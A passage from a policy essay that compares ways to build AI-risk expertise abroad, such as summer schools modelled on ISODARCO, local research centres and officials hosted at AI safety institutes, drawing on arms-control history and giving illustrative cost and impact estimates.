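A local research centre trains people year after year, in their own language, and can advise a government that would not accept a foreign expert. China's arms control profession is the best precedent. Li Bin at Tsinghua and Shen Dingli at Fudan taught the next generation of arms control specialists. The Ford Foundation's larger programme in international relations cost about $39,000 for each of its 102 fellows, several of whom also went on to teach the next generation in their field.

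Those investments took 5 to 15 years to produce a recognisable profession, which is too slow if the early forecasts for AI are right. A foundation could save several years by giving an existing group, such as a university department that works on cybersecurity or nuclear policy, the computing power and contacts to study frontier models. Even then, the experts may have little say until their government wants advice, as Soviet researchers found under Brezhnev.

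The risk of capture also changes over time. In the early years the centre depends on its foreign donor, who can influence what it studies. Once the government takes over the funding, as China's did, the experts answer to the state and may explain its policy to foreigners instead of questioning it. A centre inside a university that also earns money from teaching would be somewhat better protected from both donor and state influence.

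### The teaching arm of Pugwash

The International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts (ISODARCO) is the obvious model for a summer school on AI risk. Evangelista and colleagues note that its founders, Italian members of Pugwash, consider it the movement's teaching arm. In 1962 the physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Carlo Schaerf were at a summer course on Lake Como, where senior and junior researchers lived together for a week or two and discussed their work. According to ISODARCO, Schaerf suggested a similar course on the arms race. The first one, near Rome in June 1966, brought together 45 people from 11 countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain.

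An ISODARCO course lasts 6 to 10 days and usually has 12 to 16 lecturers and 30 to 60 participants, from students to junior diplomats and military officers. Each 45-minute lecture is followed by 45 minutes of discussion, in which the chair calls on younger participants first. Anyone may report what people discussed, but not who said it. Lecturers receive no fee, and their own institutions normally pay for their travel, which keeps the courses cheap. By October 2023, ISODARCO (2023) had counted 2,333 different participants from 110 countries. Total attendance was 4,119, so many came more than once.

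ISODARCO had its greatest success in China. In 1986 Hu Side, the weapons designer who later took part in Panofsky's talks, attended a course in Tuscany with two colleagues and proposed a similar meeting in Beijing. That meeting took place in April 1988, with 45 Chinese participants, some from the army, and eight foreigners. Panofsky first addressed a Chinese audience on arms control about seven weeks later, so he had earlier contacts to build on. The seminar became a regular event, and the sixteenth was held in Shenzhen in 2019.

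The China specialist Evan Medeiros found that these meetings gave Chinese experts their first substantial contact with foreign arms control experts (cited in Foradori and Giacomello, 2018, *Fighting nuclear proliferation through education*). American speakers introduced ideas such as de-alerting, which means keeping missiles less ready for immediate launch. For several years, the seminars were also the only occasions in China where natural scientists and political scientists could discuss these subjects openly together. A school on AI could similarly bring together a country's computer scientists and diplomats, who may never have met.

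This is good evidence that ISODARCO helped to build a profession, but much weaker evidence that it changed policy. Foradori and Giacomello have both lectured at the school, and they measure its success by its members' meetings and publications. Hu already worked in China's weapons programme and had his government's permission to travel, so the school did not create his influence. Still, three participants led to a seminar series that lasted more than 30 years, which is a remarkable result for a short course.

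ISODARCO's August 2025 course covered militarised AI and cyber conflict, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *ISODARCO Course* (2025). A course on frontier AI would also need people who test models. It should probably reserve a third of its places for working officials, because students may take too long to reach senior posts. The organisers could then invite the most promising officials to spend several months at an AI safety institute.

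### The designs side by side

The costs below are rough guesses, meant only to show scale.

| Design | How it works | Time to an effect | Cost | Exposure to capture | Best precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in a foreign ministry | Gives negotiators their own expert | Months | $150,000 per person a year | High, because a donor may pay a government's adviser | Li Bin in Geneva, 1996 |
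| Official hosted at an AI safety institute | Trains someone who already has a relevant post | About a year | $60,000 per stay | Medium, because both governments can choose who goes and what they see | American training for foreign officers |
| Joint testing | Produces results that several governments trust | One to two years | $1 million per round | Low for donors, higher for companies that supply models | The 1988 nuclear test measurements |
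| Local research centre | Trains experts and future teachers | 5 to 15 years | $500,000 a year | Medium, first from the donor and later from the state | Arms control centres at Fudan and Tsinghua |
| Summer school | Introduces people to the subject and to each other | 5 to 20 years for students, less for officials | $3,000 per participant | Low with several funders, though governments may choose whom to send | ISODARCO |

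### Two hundred junior fellows or twenty senior officials?

The following example illustrates how much depends on whom a programme recruits by applying the chain of persuasion, post, access and tipping to two groups. All the percentages are invented, and each applies to the people left after the previous step.

| | 200 junior fellows | 20 senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 60% (120 people) | 40% (8 people) |
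| In a relevant post | 30% (36) | 80% (6.4) |
| With access at the right time | 20% (7.2) | 50% (3.2) |
| Tipping a decision | 10% (0.72) | 10% (0.32) |

The junior programme is expected to change 0.72 decisions and the senior one 0.32, but the junior programme has ten times as many participants. The expected number of changed decisions per person is therefore more than four times as high for senior officials (0.016) as for junior fellows (0.0036).

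The difference comes entirely from posts and access. The officials are harder to persuade, which reduces their advantage by a third, but they are 2.7 times as likely to have a relevant post and 2.5 times as likely to have access at the right time. Even if only 9 per cent of them were persuadable, they would match the junior fellows person for person. An organiser choosing between a sympathetic graduate and a sceptical deputy minister should therefore usually pick the deputy minister.

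Faster AI progress would widen the gap. Suppose governments make most of the important decisions before the junior fellows have risen far, so that only 5 per cent of those in relevant posts have access in time, instead of 20 per cent. The expected result for all 200 junior fellows falls from 0.72 to 0.18, and the 20 officials achieve more than the fellows in total as well as per person.

Cost could reverse the comparison. If a six-month stay costs $60,000 and a summer school place costs $3,000, a funder can teach 20 juniors for the price of one official's stay. On the original figures for posts, access and tipping, the school would match the stay per dollar if it persuaded only 13 per cent of its students. That assumes the other figures stay as high as a full fellowship's, which is doubtful after a one-week school, but the lower cost is clearly a large advantage.

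These figures may also be too high. At the junior rate, ISODARCO's 2,333 participants would have changed about eight government decisions since 1966, but it is hard to identify one. Even if the figures are right, the programme with 200 fellows would have a nearly even chance of changing no decisions, assuming the fellows act independently. A funder who judged the programme after five years by whether a law had changed would often shut it down even though it was working as well as anyone could expect.

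### A date to prepare for

Some of the right moments are scheduled in advance, though most of these calculations treat them as luck. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that it would use the role to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents, as well as beneficial uses of AI.

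Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa belong to the G20 but not to the network of AI institutes, so their negotiators may have few people at home to ask what an independent check of a frontier model involves. A specialist who joined one of their foreign ministries early in 2027 could help while the compact was still being negotiated. An official could spend six weeks at an AI safety institute in the spring and return in time to comment on drafts. A student at an August summer school or a new research centre will almost certainly be too late to influence the text, though either could help carry out the compact later.

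Hatz's review gives a historical reason to prepare ambitious proposals as well as modest ones. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider plans for international control that would normally have seemed naive. Those plans failed, and the compact may also fail or become too vague to matter. Even then, people who prepared for it would have drafts and contacts ready for the next summit or serious accident.

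Preparing for a summit also tempts donors to seek too much influence. If a British foundation placed advisers in six delegations negotiating a British proposal, the other governments would be right to object. The objection would be weaker if each adviser worked on what their own country needed from the compact, and on reasons to reject parts of it.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Having several funders can protect a programme from the wishes of any one of them. ISODARCO has taken money from American foundations, a German one, the Italian research council, universities and local institutions. A programme on AI could cap each donor's share of its funding at a third and refuse money from AI companies and their large shareholders. The cap would offer less protection if the donors all shared one outlook, so the programme should look for some that do not worry much about AI catastrophe. This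 funding would be less secure, because raising many small grants takes time and any of them may end. Foradori and Giacomello report that a lack of money forced ISODARCO to cut back to one course a year from 2005, which a single rich patron might have prevented.

A programme should publish who its donors are, how much they give and what stakes they hold in AI companies, so that outsiders can judge the funding for themselves. It should also ask funds that pass on other people's money to name the original source. Horizon might have drawn less criticism if it had done this from the start. Some donors will refuse and take their money elsewhere. Disclosure may also harm fellows, because a public list of alumni could end careers in a country that is hostile to foreign funding. There, the programme could tell each fellow's employer everything and publish only the donors and totals, though outsiders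 would then find it harder to check where fellows had gone.

Local partners should have a large say in who takes part and what they discuss. The Beijing seminar lasted partly because a Chinese participant had proposed it and Chinese institutions helped to run it. But a government that chooses the participants can choose loyal ones, and a ministry that sets the agenda may turn a course on catastrophic risk into one on attracting data centres. As a compromise, the organisers could draw lots among more local nominees than there are places, and each side could put a few topics on the agenda that the other could not remove.

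Participants also need to be able to disagree. ISODARCO has never issued a political statement, so nobody has to sign one to stay in favour. But this means it can't put public pressure on governments, as the AI dialogues try to do with their signed statements, and it has less to show its funders. Its rule against attributing remarks helps people speak freely, but not if a colleague in the room reports back to their government.

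A programme on AI should also invite serious critics of its view, such as Kapoor and colleagues, to teach. This would probably reduce the number of fellows it persuades. If the share in the illustrative junior programme fell from 60 to 45 per cent, the expected number of changed decisions would fall from 0.72 to 0.54. But fellows who had heard the best objections would be better at answering them in a minister's office. Their chance of changing a decision would need to rise only from 10 to about 13 per cent to make up the loss.
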